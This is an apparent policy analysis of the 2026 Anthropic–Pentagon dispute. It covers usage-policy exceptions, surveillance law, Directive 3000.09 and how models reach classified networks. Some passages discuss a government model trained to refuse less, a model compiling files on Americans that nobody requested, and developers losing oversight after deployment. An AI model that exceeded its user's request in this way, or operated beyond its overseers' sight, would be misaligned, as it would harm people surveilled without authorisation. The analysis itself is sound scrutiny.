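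National security concerns have already led Anthropic, a private company, to limit who can use its model. Amodei says the company gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue to stop companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party from using Claude.

Many of the outside briefs rely on this argument. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation (2026), a free-market group, argues that a government choosing a vendor must consider any ethical limits the vendor sets on its product. It concludes that the Pentagon could lawfully have ended its own contract with Anthropic, but objects to the campaign that followed across the rest of the government.

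Technology trade associations are more concerned about their members' contracts. TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026) points out that since 1994 Congress has told agencies to buy commercially available technology wherever practicable. Suppliers usually sell these products to the government on much the same terms they offer other customers. TechNet expects companies to reconsider selling to the government if a disagreement over those terms can lead it to declare them a security risk. TechNet does not argue that Anthropic's two limits are good. A preference for commercial terms also does not oblige the Pentagon to accept every term.

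Anthropic's varied supporters in the appeals court include the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, as well as a group of Catholic moral theologians, former secretaries of the armed services and retired senior officers. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Amicus Brief in Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (2026) supports Anthropic while accepting that Congress gave the Pentagon substantial power over supply-chain risks. According to Gizmodo, former military and intelligence officials, including the former CIA director Michael Hayden, also signed an open letter that called the designation "a dangerous precedent". Someone can sign such a letter or brief and still think Anthropic was foolish to refuse the Pentagon's terms.

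The freedom argument fails if the buyer has no other supplier, or if the seller has already promised to supply what it now withholds. The Pentagon was close to having no other supplier in early 2026, but was no longer in that position by September.

Even when the argument succeeds, it shows that developers have a right to set limits, but not that they should. It protects OpenAI's decision to sign with the Pentagon as fully as Anthropic's decision not to, so it proves less than Anthropic's supporters might want.

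### Objections to private limits

Hegseth's complaint about "unelected tech executives" has some support within the industry. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was "bad for society" when companies abandon democratic norms because they dislike who is in power, which Fortune (2026) took as aimed at Anthropic. The timing of Anthropic's limits does not fit that description, since both were already in place under President Biden.

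The broader objection, that a company has no mandate to decide how a country defends itself, applies whatever Anthropic's motives are. Anthropic's defenders can reply that its limits apply only to its own product. The Pentagon can buy or build another model without those limits, which it could not do if they were law.

This reply depends on rivals being willing to do what Anthropic will not, and critics cite that willingness to argue that refusing is pointless. OpenAI signed its agreement for classified networks on the day of Anthropic's deadline. Switching takes time, and TechNet says some of its members would need at least six months to replace Claude in their own products, but the refusal did not stop the military from using AI for classified work.

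The government's ability to buy from another company weakens the values argument most, because Americans are no better protected if a rival's model compiles the same files on the same people. It also weakens the reliability argument, unless the rival's model is more dependable, because troops and civilians would face the same danger. Anthropic would still avoid contributing to the harm, which is enough for some people. The freedom argument is unaffected, since one of its premises is that the buyer can go elsewhere.

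Anthropic's limits are easiest to defend as a private choice when they make little difference to what the government can do. If every capable developer refused, the limits would have a real effect, but the objection that companies have no mandate would also be strongest. Nearly 900 Google and OpenAI employees called for something close to an industry-wide refusal in an open letter, reported by Fortune, that urged their leaders to refuse to deploy AI for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous lethal targeting.

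Critics can also object that a limit does not protect the public if the company is free to lift it. Anthropic had already given up its other restrictions for the Pentagon. It is a public-benefit corporation, which is supposed to serve the public as well as its shareholders, and its lawyers say that dropping the last two restrictions would conflict with its mission. But that legal form does not itself prohibit surveillance or weapons work, and new leaders could interpret the mission differently.

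Anthropic kept the two limits in February, despite the threatened consequences. That is good evidence of what its present leaders will do, but it does not show that the limits work. The company cannot see how the Pentagon uses Claude or enforce its policy there, so the public was relying on the Pentagon to keep its word. The ACLU and CDT still call Anthropic's push for limits critical, because they think American privacy law is decades behind the technology. If they are right about the law, a weak private limit may be worth having until Congress passes a better law.

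## Whether published safety commitments cover government use at all

If applied as written, the public rules of Anthropic and OpenAI would exclude much of what an army might want from AI. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, as it stood in late November 2026, bans software for operating weapons, including "targeting, fire control, or engagement". It also bans tracking people without their consent, and gives "battlefield management" as an example. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, ban "weapons development, procurement, or use".

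The Pentagon has used both companies' models anyway, because both companies reserve the right to make exceptions for governments. A Pentagon demand can therefore conflict with a company's commitments only where those commitments still apply to the Pentagon.

### The texts in force

Each company spreads its commitments over several documents. Anthropic trains Claude on a constitution, and its frontier safety framework is the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July. Under the framework, Anthropic publishes Risk Reports on its models. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI of the version adopted in February, describes which models these reports cover.

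OpenAI's counterpart to the constitution is the Model Spec, a public description of how the company wants its models to behave. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) lists several "red-line principles", including that its models should never facilitate mass surveillance. On 29 October 2026, the company reorganised the document around five values, as it announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the red lines unchanged. OpenAI also published *Principles for National Security Partnerships* in July 2026, which deals with military, intelligence and police customers.

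| Document | Government customers named? | Exceptions, and who grants them | Does it cover a model built only for government? | Must the company publish tests of such a model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: usage policy | Yes, "certain governmental customers" | Yes, by contract, "in Anthropic's judgment" | Yes, unless a contract changes the terms | No |
| Anthropic: constitution | Not in its statement of scope | Anthropic decides which models it fits | Not fully; some specialised models "don't fully fit" | No; it concerns behaviour |
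| GovAI on Anthropic's framework, version 3.0 | No; scope depends on how Anthropic deploys a model | Anthropic judges which internal models need a report | Unclear | Only if the model counts as "publicly deployed", or as a risky internal one |
| OpenAI: usage policies | Yes | Yes, by OpenAI, "case-by-case" | Yes, as an OpenAI service | No |
| OpenAI: national security principles | Yes | None, "regardless of the partner" | Yes | No |
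| OpenAI: Model Spec red lines | No | None stated | Yes, "across all deployments of our models" | No |

Google and xAI also sell to the Pentagon, and they set aside their models' usual safeguards to supply its unclassified systems. One person familiar with the talks told Axios that an "all lawful use" rule hardly matters there, because staff would mostly use the models to make PowerPoint slides a little faster. Classified work is more sensitive. A senior official said in February that one company had already accepted "all lawful use" at every level of classification, and another source identified it as xAI. If that is right, any stricter rule xAI publishes for Grok doesn't apply to the Pentagon's lawful uses.

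### Who decides on an exception

Anthropic can sign a contract that adapts its restrictions to a government customer's mission and legal powers, provided it judges that the remaining restrictions and safeguards are adequate. In December 2025, its help page *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* listed the factors it considers, including whether the model suits the task, what the agency may legally do, what protects against misuse and mistakes, and how much independent and democratic oversight the agency has. Anthropic also counted an agency's willingness to keep talking to it as a reason to relax its rules. That criterion may help explain the quarrel with Michael, who complained of having to call the company for permission.

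OpenAI forbids national security, intelligence and law enforcement work "without our review and approval". It can also exempt a particular partner from other rules, but only for the use and conditions it has approved.

The main difference is that OpenAI publishes minimum requirements for every government customer. Customers must preserve human judgement and accountability over high-stakes decisions, including the use of force, and may not use OpenAI's tools for mass domestic surveillance or to evade the law or oversight. Anthropic's public policy has no equivalent list. Someone who read it in November 2026 would not have learned that Anthropic had lost its Pentagon business over two limits, or that it had been willing to give up most of the others.

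OpenAI's minimum is easier to find but also quite flexible. In its national security principles, OpenAI opposes weapons that select and attack targets "without appropriate levels of human authorization and human-defined operational parameters". It adds that appropriate judgement "does not require a human decision on every discrete system action". People must instead make informed decisions about the type of target, the area, the duration and the other constraints on the system. The principles might therefore allow an officer to send armed drones into a valley for two hours with orders to attack any tank they find, even though no human would approve each strike.

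*Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026), which OpenAI published with the principles on 8 July, repeats the company's earlier, simpler statement that its Pentagon agreement forbids using its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems". It calls that restriction consistent with the principles. The two may be consistent if OpenAI does not count the drones in the valley as autonomous, but many readers of the simpler statement would expect it to rule those drones out.

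OpenAI plans to settle such questions through precedent, with its decisions on particular contracts gradually clarifying what the principles mean. It promises to share these precedents "with the company", within legal and security limits, but makes no similar promise to the public. The public therefore might not know what OpenAI has decided "appropriate human judgment" permits.

This makes it harder to say when either company has broken its commitments. If Anthropic lets an intelligence agency analyse foreign communications, it is using a power it publicly reserved. But it would break its policy if it granted an exception it did not believe was safe, for instance because an official had threatened it. The public contract might look the same in both cases, so an outsider could tell them apart only by knowing why Anthropic agreed.

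There is a reasonable case for this discretion. A rule against tracking people without their consent is sensible for a private detective, but would stop an intelligence service from doing most of its job. One rule for both would either be too weak for the public or exclude the intelligence service. This only justifies having different rules, and a company could still publish the ones it applies to governments.

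### The terms the Pentagon actually had

The August 2026 order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California is the best evidence of how far Anthropic's exceptions went. The Pentagon's version of Anthropic's usage policy allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis but kept the two prohibitions that Anthropic later defended.

This is looser than Anthropic's public description of its exceptions. In December 2025 the company's help page gave foreign intelligence analysis as its example of what it might allow "carefully selected government entities" to do. Anthropic wrote that all its other restrictions remained, including those on designing or using weapons, domestic surveillance and "malicious cyber operations". It also limited the exceptions to models at AI Safety Level 2, which do not need the stricter protections that its framework sets for higher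 levels.

Both accounts could be accurate if Anthropic does not consider an authorised military cyber operation malicious. The help page may also have been out of date. Either way, a member of the public who relied on it would probably have underestimated what the Pentagon could do with Claude.

The order also establishes that the Pentagon's demand conflicted with an existing commitment, because the policy for the Pentagon's own work contained the two prohibitions. But these were much narrower than the public policy's bans on almost all weapons work and on tracking anyone without consent. Critics who compare the any-lawful-use clause with the public policy therefore overstate how much Anthropic was still refusing.

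A company with a general ban on weapons work still has to decide where weapons work begins. In early 2026 OpenAI had a limited role in a bid for a Pentagon contest to develop software for autonomous drones. According to Axios, that role was to translate spoken commands into digital instructions, and did not include drone control, weapon integration or target selection. OpenAI could say that it was not developing a weapon, but someone who thinks the commands are part of the weapon would disagree, and the published ban on "weapons development" does not settle the point.

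### Models that the public never uses

A usage policy covers what customers do. Developers mostly had public products in mind when they wrote their promises about a model's own behaviour and about testing it.

Anthropic says its constitution is for "mainline, general-access Claude models" and that some of its specialised models do not fully fit it. It says it will keep evaluating how to make those models meet the constitution's core objectives. Claude Gov may well be one of them, although Anthropic's statement does not name it. A government request for a version of Claude that departs from the constitution would therefore not necessarily require Anthropic to break a promise.

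The gap in the testing rules may be more important. Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. GovAI says the reports cover "all publicly deployed models", and also internal models if Anthropic determines that they could pose significant risks beyond those of its public ones. A model supplied only to the Pentagon is neither publicly available nor internal to Anthropic. Anthropic could close the gap by counting every model it supplies to an outside customer as publicly deployed, but the ordinary meaning of the words does not require it to.

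How much this matters depends on how different the government model is. If Claude Gov behaves almost exactly like a commercial model that Anthropic has reported on, the public report covers most of the risks. If Anthropic has trained it to refuse less, the public results are a poor guide to what the model will help with.

Developers have good reason to keep some test details secret, since a list of the prompts that make a military model fail would help an enemy. They could still disclose whether the tests took place. Anthropic's current framework has sections on redactions and external review, so the company already has procedures it could extend to government models. It could announce that it had tested a government model and let reviewers with security clearances read the full results.

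OpenAI's red lines appear to leave no such gap, because the company says they guide its approach "across all deployments of our models". That would include the "Mission Models" named in the disputed Pentagon contract document that The Intercept obtained. But in a June 2026 statement published by Amnesty International, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its "commercial model behavior standards" are designed to prevent its models from facilitating harms such as mass domestic surveillance. The word "commercial" may only be loose drafting, but if it was deliberate, a government model might follow different standards.

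The red lines are also a small part of the Model Spec. Most of the rest is detailed rules, some of which OpenAI can change for a particular deployment by sending the model its own instructions. In the 2025 version, OpenAI promised to be open about significant changes of this kind, especially where they could affect people's fundamental rights, but only for products it sells directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT. OpenAI could therefore train a model for the Pentagon that refused far fewer requests and still stay within its red lines, and the Model Spec would not require it to tell anyone.

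It is unclear how the Model Spec's red lines fit with some military work. One is that OpenAI's models should never facilitate the "creation of cyber, biological or nuclear weapons". Yet OpenAI's national security principles do not categorically exclude offensive military operations, and a program written to break into an enemy's air defences could reasonably be called a cyber weapon. The Model Spec gives weapons of mass destruction as its example, so OpenAI may mean only the most destructive cyber weapons. If it means all of them, an any-lawful-use clause would conflict with the Model Spec whenever the Pentagon wanted to build one legally.

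### How the commitments changed

Developers have loosened several of their commitments since governments became customers, but the earliest important change tightened them. In 2018 Google's engineers revolted over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Axios describes the company as badly divided, and it abandoned the deal. That June, partly in response to employees' objections to the contract, Google published principles pledging not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms.

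Google removed the pledge in February 2025. Its executives explained at the time that there was a global competition for AI leadership, and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together, including on national security. Later that year Google agreed to develop prototypes for the Pentagon. The explanation is good evidence that Google wanted to be free to do such work, but neither it nor the order of events shows that any official asked for the change.

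OpenAI removed its ban on use for "military and warfare" in January 2024 but kept its ban on developing weapons, according to *OpenAI is softening its stance on military use*, a news item relaying The Intercept's reporting. In its policy change log entry for 10 January 2024, OpenAI says it updated the policies "to be clearer and provide more service-specific guidance" and does not mention the military. The company told reporters that it was already working on cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and that it had been unclear whether the old wording allowed this. By OpenAI's own account, a government project was therefore at least part of the reason for the change, though that account contains no sign of pressure from DARPA.

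Anthropic kept its public restrictions and made exceptions to them. In *Expanding access to Claude for government* (June 2024), it announced contractual exceptions for selected agencies and said it was adapting its agreements to governments' "unique needs, missions, and legal authorities". This is direct evidence that the needs of government customers caused the change. Suppliers make such exceptions for customers they want, and nobody had yet threatened Anthropic.

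Anthropic's agreement to drop all but two of its limits for the Pentagon, which neither side disputes in court, is the clearest case of a company giving up restrictions in response to a demand. Anthropic made these concessions before Hegseth's ultimatum in February, so ordinary contract bargaining removed more of its limits than the threat to designate it a supply-chain risk did.

Anthropic told the court that it refused to give up the last two restrictions because abandoning limits it had "determined are essential" would erode its founding purpose. This implies that the company did not regard the many restrictions it did give up as essential, at least for this customer.

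Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a substantial revision, also took effect on 24 February, the day of Hegseth's ultimatum. It introduced a public roadmap of safety goals, which GovAI note that Anthropic describes as "no hard commitments". Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the revision broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions.

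The evidence suggests that the timing of the two events was a coincidence. Anthropic is unlikely to have written a new framework in response to an ultimatum it received the same day. The Pentagon had been pressing the company for months, so earlier pressure could in principle have influenced the revision. But the Pentagon wanted freedom to use Claude, and a looser promise about testing would not have given it that. Hegseth's 30-day deadline for new models did not require Anthropic to test less either, because it runs from their public release. An internal message linking the revision to the negotiations would change this assessment.

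OpenAI's changes in 2026 are harder to classify. It signed its agreement for classified networks in February and published its national security principles in July, as it was expanding its work with the United States and allied governments. Before publishing the principles, it held listening sessions with employees and engaged David Kris, a national security expert, to help run the process and give independent judgement. OpenAI attributes the "evolution in our approach" to changes in AI capabilities, safeguards and threats from abroad. Government business clearly prompted the principles, which would have little purpose without it. But they also apply to the existing Pentagon agreement, so they limit a customer OpenAI already had, while making explicit that work on targeting is "not categorically disallowed".

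In October OpenAI wrote these principles into its usage policies. The requirement for approval predates the Pentagon dispute. A copy of OpenAI's *Usage policies* from 3 October 2025 already prohibits use for "national security or intelligence purposes without our review and approval". By November 2026 the company had added law enforcement to the uses that require approval.

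## Whether "any lawful use" is a sufficient limit

An any-lawful-use clause restrains the military only as far as the law does, and American law differs greatly between the two uses that Anthropic refused. Several statutes govern surveillance, but Congress wrote them mainly to control how agencies obtain information, and they put much less restriction on what a computer does with it afterwards. No statute bans lethal autonomous weapons, and the most detailed American rule on them is a directive that the Pentagon issued and can rewrite.

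### Surveillance with and without a warrant

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people against unreasonable searches and seizures. Police who want to read a suspect's email normally need a warrant, which requires persuading a judge that they have probable cause. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978 set up a similar procedure for surveillance of suspected spies and terrorists. The government must generally persuade a special court, which sits in secret, that there is probable cause to believe the target is a foreign power or its agent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026).

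Other routes to Americans' data need no individual order from a judge.

| What an agency wants | What it generally needs first |
|---|---|
| Emails of an American suspected of a crime | A warrant |
| Calls of an American suspected of working for a foreign power | An individual order from the FISA court |
| Emails of a foreigner abroad, held by a US company | The court's yearly approval of the whole programme |
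| An American's messages to that foreigner, once collected | Approval inside the agency, though one trial court has required a warrant |
| Location records on sale from a data broker | The purchase price, and compliance with the agency's own rules |

Data brokers collect and resell personal information, including the locations that phone apps record. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the government generally needs a warrant to obtain a person's long-term location history from a phone company. But that case was about forcing a company to hand over records, and brokers sell them willingly. In 2021 the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency told a senator that it bought phone location data and did not think *Carpenter* required a warrant to do so. More than 25 civil society groups asked Congress in November 2026 to close this "data broker loophole", according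 to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

The largest programme without individual warrants operates under Section 702 of FISA. The FISA court approves general procedures for up to a year, and agencies then choose their own targets, who must be foreigners believed to be outside the United States. American phone, email and cloud companies must hand over the targets' communications. The government estimates that it had 349,823 targets in 2025. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, says the programme captures an American's information only when a target is talking to or about that person.

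Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026 because Congress had not extended it, but collection continues under existing court orders. Sledge (2026) reports in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that the latest order lasts until 17 March 2027. After that, the government would generally need a separate court order for each target. Himes and other leading Democrats want to renew the law before the new Congress takes office in January, while Senator Ron Wyden opposes renewal without major reforms. As of 18 November, negotiators had not decided whether to include renewal in the annual defence bill.

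Wyden and his allies mostly want to require a warrant when an agency searches the collected messages for a particular American. *Section 702*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues against this requirement by analogy with tax records. The FBI needs no warrant to get a tax-fraud suspect's returns from the tax authority, because the government already holds them lawfully. The FISA court has accepted this reasoning four times, by CSIS's count. A federal trial court rejected it in February 2025 in *United States v. Hasbajrami*. According to the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement*, it was the first court to require probable cause and a judge's approval for each search that uses an American's name or other identifier, unless an established exception applies. In March 2026 the case was on appeal for the second time.

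Both sides can cite the FBI's record. According to the encyclopedia article *FBI Section 702 query violations*, FBI staff made more than 278,000 improper searches of surveillance databases between 2020 and early 2022, including searches for protesters, journalists and donors to a congressional campaign. The bureau then changed its procedures, and its published count of searches for Americans' data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, before rising to 7,413 in 2025. Goitein (2026), a critic of the programme, told Congress that the true number may be much higher because the FBI did not track all its searches.

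### What changes when a model does the reading

If the government may freely read whatever it lawfully holds, it may also have a model read all of it. Section 702 defined a query as using search terms to retrieve communications. It is unclear how well a rule about queries would cover a model that reads a whole database and reports anyone who seems suspicious, because the model might never search for a particular American. Section 702's rules do not apply to purchased data.

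The labour of reading used to limit surveillance in practice, and a rough calculation shows how far AI has removed that limit. Suppose an agency wants to read 2,000 words a day about each of ten million people, from messages, posts and purchased records. That is 20 billion words a day, or about 27 billion tokens, the fragments of text by which developers charge.

In October 2025 Anthropic priced Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, at $1 per million tokens read and $5 per million tokens written. The calculation below uses those prices and assumes that the model writes a 30-token note on each person. It also assumes that each human analyst costs $400 a day and reads 100,000 words a day, which takes about seven hours at 250 words a minute.

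| | Model | Human analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Needed each day | 27 billion tokens read, 0.3 billion written | 200,000 people |
| Cost per day | About $28,000 | $80 million |
| Cost per year | About $10 million | About $29 billion |
| Cost per year for each person watched | About $1 | About $2,900 |

The model is nearly 3,000 times cheaper than the analysts, and would still be nearly 300 times cheaper if it cost ten times as much. This estimate leaves out the cost of buying the data and running a model on a classified network, which could easily exceed the cost of the reading itself. But a large agency could afford a bill several times higher.

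The model would also make mistakes. If it flagged one person in a thousand, it would produce 10,000 names a day, and most of them might be innocent. But an agency that could never have hired 200,000 analysts to check everyone may well have the 200 it would need to read everything the model had processed about those 10,000 people.

Anthropic also told the Pentagon by email that using Claude for this work could mean "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. For example, an analyst might ask a model to trace a foreign suspect's contacts, and the model might also assemble files on the suspect's American relatives. The analyst would have given a lawful instruction but received information that nobody had asked for or approved.

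### Directive 3000.09

Officials can point to a specific rule on weapons, the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, which it defines as weapons that can select and attack targets on their own once activated. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets, or specific group of targets, that an operator has selected.

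For example, an officer who sends a missile against a particular formation of enemy tanks is using a semi-autonomous weapon. If the officer instead programs the missile to find and attack any tank of a certain model in the next valley, the weapon is autonomous, because the officer has selected a type of tank rather than a specific group of tanks.

The Pentagon must design both kinds so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...". The directive doesn't define that phrase, as the Arms Control Association pointed out when the 2023 version appeared, but the conditions for approving an autonomous weapon give some idea of what it means. Officials must verify that the weapon will complete its attacks within a period and an area that match the commander's intentions, and that it will stop or ask for further instructions if it can't. They must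 also check that the design accounts for the risk to people and things that are not targets.

Nobody has to approve each strike if a commander has decided beforehand where, when and against what to use the weapon. The same is true under OpenAI's national security principles, but Anthropic's limit was stricter.

Three senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and three must approve it before the military fields it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering, currently Emil Michael, in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition in the second.

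Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, as are certain operator-supervised defensive systems that attack equipment rather than people. Michael's example of a laser protecting a sleeping base from hundreds of drones would probably be exempt if an operator could stop the laser. The Pentagon's rules therefore already treat one of the cases he used against Anthropic as less worrying than other autonomous weapons.

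The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need", at the request of any of the four officials who conduct it. The directive does not define urgency or set a time limit on waivers. A waiver covers only the review, so the requirement for human judgement and the duty to obey the law of war still apply.

Outsiders cannot easily judge how well the review works. DefenseScoop (2023) reported that in March 2019, more than six years after the first version of the directive, a Pentagon spokesperson said no weapon had yet been required to go through the review. This could mean that the military was not building weapons that needed it, or that it categorized its weapons to avoid review. More recently, Eisner (2026) reported in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* that, according to a congressional watchdog,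 officials had acknowledged that Pentagon AI projects, some of them weapons, do not always closely follow the department's own AI guidelines.

Much of what a language model does in war falls outside the review. The directive treats a weapon that finds and ranks targets as semi-autonomous if an operator still chooses which to attack. It does not cover cyber operations or software that is not part of a weapon system. A model on a planning network that drafts a list of buildings to bomb may therefore fall outside the directive. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon would have to change its definitions to treat the whole chain from finding a target to striking it as a weapon system. The directive also binds only the Pentagon. The Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic notes that it does not apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad, or to police and border agencies.

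The law of war applies to every military operation, and it covers part of Anthropic's concern about reliability. It forbids attacks that fail to distinguish civilians from military targets, so the Pentagon could not legally use a weapon that was unable to tell them apart. The Pentagon's lawyers must also review each autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon before the department acquires it. Anthropic's limit matters when a weapon is good enough to pass that review but still makes more fatal mistakes than trained soldiers would, or when the lawyers and the developer disagree about how good the weapon is.

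### A rule the Pentagon can rewrite

Only Congress can change a statute, normally with the president's signature, but the Pentagon can change a directive by itself. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defence, approved the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, and one of her successors could replace it without a vote in Congress. A 2023 law requires the department to notify the congressional defence committees of any change within 30 days, but it does not let them block one.

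In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, President Trump ordered Hegseth to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline passed on 3 September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December. The January 2023 text is therefore still the best public guide to its policy.

The update could strengthen or weaken safeguards. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, supports a limited revision because people still disagree about what an autonomous weapon is, and clearer definitions could close some of the gaps. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth a week after the memorandum to warn that a rapid rewrite might shorten testing or make it harder for commanders to exercise judgement over the use of force. Gallego has some reason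 to worry, because Hegseth's January memorandum puts speed ahead of perfect alignment.

Such rules can disappear quickly. The same presidential memorandum rescinded President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security and the guidance issued under it. That guidance had forbidden agencies to use AI to track people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights. Some of that tracking would still be unconstitutional, but the explicit rule is gone. President Trump's memorandum instead bars AI from "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", a ban that does not restrict lawful, authorised surveillance. It also calls for a classified annex and provides that nobody can enforce any part of the memorandum in court.

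It is unclear whether violating Directive 3000.09 would breach an any-lawful-use clause. Officers have to follow the department's directives and can face discipline if they don't. But a court might reasonably decide that "lawful" refers to the Constitution, statutes and treaties, not to internal policy that the department can waive. A developer that relies on the directive should therefore name it in the contract.

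A clause that permits "any lawful use" without giving a date most naturally covers whatever is lawful at the time of use. If Congress required warrants for purchased data next year, the clause would become narrower without renegotiation. If Congress gave the agencies new powers, or the Pentagon relaxed its directive, the military could do more with a model already delivered. A usage policy with its own prohibitions would stay the same in both cases.

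### Who decides what is lawful

Supporters of relying on the law can argue that it is a sufficient limit even if it is imperfect. Government lawyers review operations and weapons, judges supervise surveillance, and congressional committees receive classified briefings. Supporters can also point out that oversight inside the government uncovered the FBI's improper searches, and that the number of searches then fell.

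The first person to interpret the law is usually a lawyer for the agency that wants to act. The Defense Intelligence Agency, for example, acted on its own interpretation of *Carpenter* before any court had tested it. That interpretation may be right, since the Supreme Court has not ruled on whether *Carpenter* covers purchased data. But under an any-lawful-use clause, a developer would have had no contractual reason to object.

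Secrecy makes a mistaken interpretation of the law much harder to correct. From 2006 the FISA court accepted the government's argument that a law on obtaining records "relevant" to terrorism investigations covered the phone records of nearly all Americans. The public learned of this only in 2013, when the contractor Edward Snowden leaked a court order. In 2015 a federal appeals court held that the statute had never authorised the programme. Between 2006 and 2013, officials would have told any supplier who asked that the programme was lawful, and they could have cited a court to support that answer.

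People who suspect that an agency is watching them can rarely sue. The Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to Section 702 in 2013 because the plaintiffs, who included Amnesty International USA, could not show that the government had intercepted their communications. Hasbajrami could bring his challenge because he was a defendant in a criminal case. If a model put an American's name on a watchlist and no prosecution followed, that person would probably never find out.

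Phone and cloud companies, which hold the data, can contest a Section 702 order before the FISA court, but a developer that has sold the Pentagon a model has no order to contest, because the government is not asking it for anything more.

Secret interpretations of the law remain a concern. In the spring of 2026, the Republican chair and the senior Democrat of the Senate Intelligence Committee asked the government to publish the FISA court's March order within 15 days. By early December it had not done so. The government often publishes such orders in redacted form some months later, so the delay may be routine, but for now the public cannot read the order that makes the programme lawful.

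When Section 702 was about to lapse, two Republican committee chairs, Senators Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, urged the administration in a letter of 6 June to draft, if necessary, an executive order authorising surveillance to continue without Congress. Such an order might not survive in court, but until a judge ruled against it, the government's lawyers would presumably treat surveillance under it as lawful, and so as permitted by an any-lawful-use clause.

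### Whether Congress or a company should close the gaps

The government's supporters reply that Congress should close any gaps in the law, and that some of them are deliberate. In April 2024 the House of Representatives rejected, on a tied vote, a warrant requirement for searching Section 702 data. An AI company that refused to allow those searches without a warrant would be imposing a rule that the House had rejected.

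This reply is stronger for some gaps in the law than for others. Congress has debated searches of Section 702 data for years, and its decision not to require a warrant deserves some respect. But it has never voted on whether an agency may have a model read purchased records about ten million people, at about $1 per person per year. Anthropic told the Pentagon that existing law "was not written to address" what AI makes possible, and the history supports that claim for this use. Congress could not have planned for it when it passed FISA in 1978, and even in 2024 legislators were arguing mainly about searches by people.

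Congress has also left the central question about autonomous weapons to the Pentagon, whose directive is the main rule. That may soon change, since a Senate panel has approved rules on such weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. International law is unlikely to settle the question sooner, because governments agreed only in November 2026 to begin drafting rules, and those rules may not be binding.

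Congress can still act while a developer keeps its own limit. If Congress expressly authorises the use, the developer can reconsider, and if Congress forbids it, the limit becomes redundant. Until Congress acts, the Pentagon may have to do without a useful model or buy another one.

For surveillance, "any lawful use" is a poor substitute for the limit Anthropic wanted. It would permit an agency to buy and analyse records about millions of Americans without a warrant, which is close to the example Amodei gave when he refused. The difference is smaller for weapons, because the 2023 directive and the law of war would rule out the most reckless uses, as long as the directive remains in force and the Pentagon follows it. But an approved autonomous weapon could still kill people whom no one had chosen as targets, and Anthropic's limit would have prevented the Pentagon from using Claude for that.

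## Whether a developer can see or enforce its limits on a classified network

Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude on classified networks, and it could not enforce its two limits there. Another developer might keep more control, depending on how its model reaches a classified network and who runs it there.

Much of the technical detail in Judge Lin's August order for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California comes from a declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector. He works for one of the parties, but the government's lawyers relied on his description of the Pentagon's testing in their argument.

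### From the developer to the network

Amodei says Anthropic was the first frontier AI company to put its models on the US government's classified networks, so it had no competitor's arrangement to copy. A Claude model gets there in roughly five steps:

1. Anthropic trains a version of Claude for national security customers.
2. It hands the finished model to the Pentagon or to a prime contractor, a company that holds a contract directly with the department.
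3. Outside cloud providers and the Pentagon test the model, comparing its answers with baseline results and with human responses. Anthropic answers their questions and requests.
4. If the Pentagon approves the model, it runs in a secure government environment, where military users typically reach it through a contractor's software.
5. When the Pentagon wants a newer model, the process starts again.

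Anthropic makes its main safety choices in the first step. It said in *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025) that it had built the government models from agencies' feedback and given them "the same rigorous safety testing" as its other models. However, they do not have the same guardrails. Anthropic explained in its appeal brief that commercial Claude may refuse to work with classified material and that it trained Claude Gov to handle such material better. Anthropic had therefore used training to remove an obstacle for its military customers well before the Pentagon demanded that it allow all lawful uses.

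After the fourth step, Anthropic has no access to the model and no connection through which to send it anything. The deployed model's weights stay the same however many prompts it processes. In his March memorandum, Michael nevertheless warned that Claude might "drift", or degrade as Anthropic introduced new data. He also described an audit of the Pentagon's existing Anthropic technology for malicious or unintended intrusions, but the government did not claim that the audit had found any.

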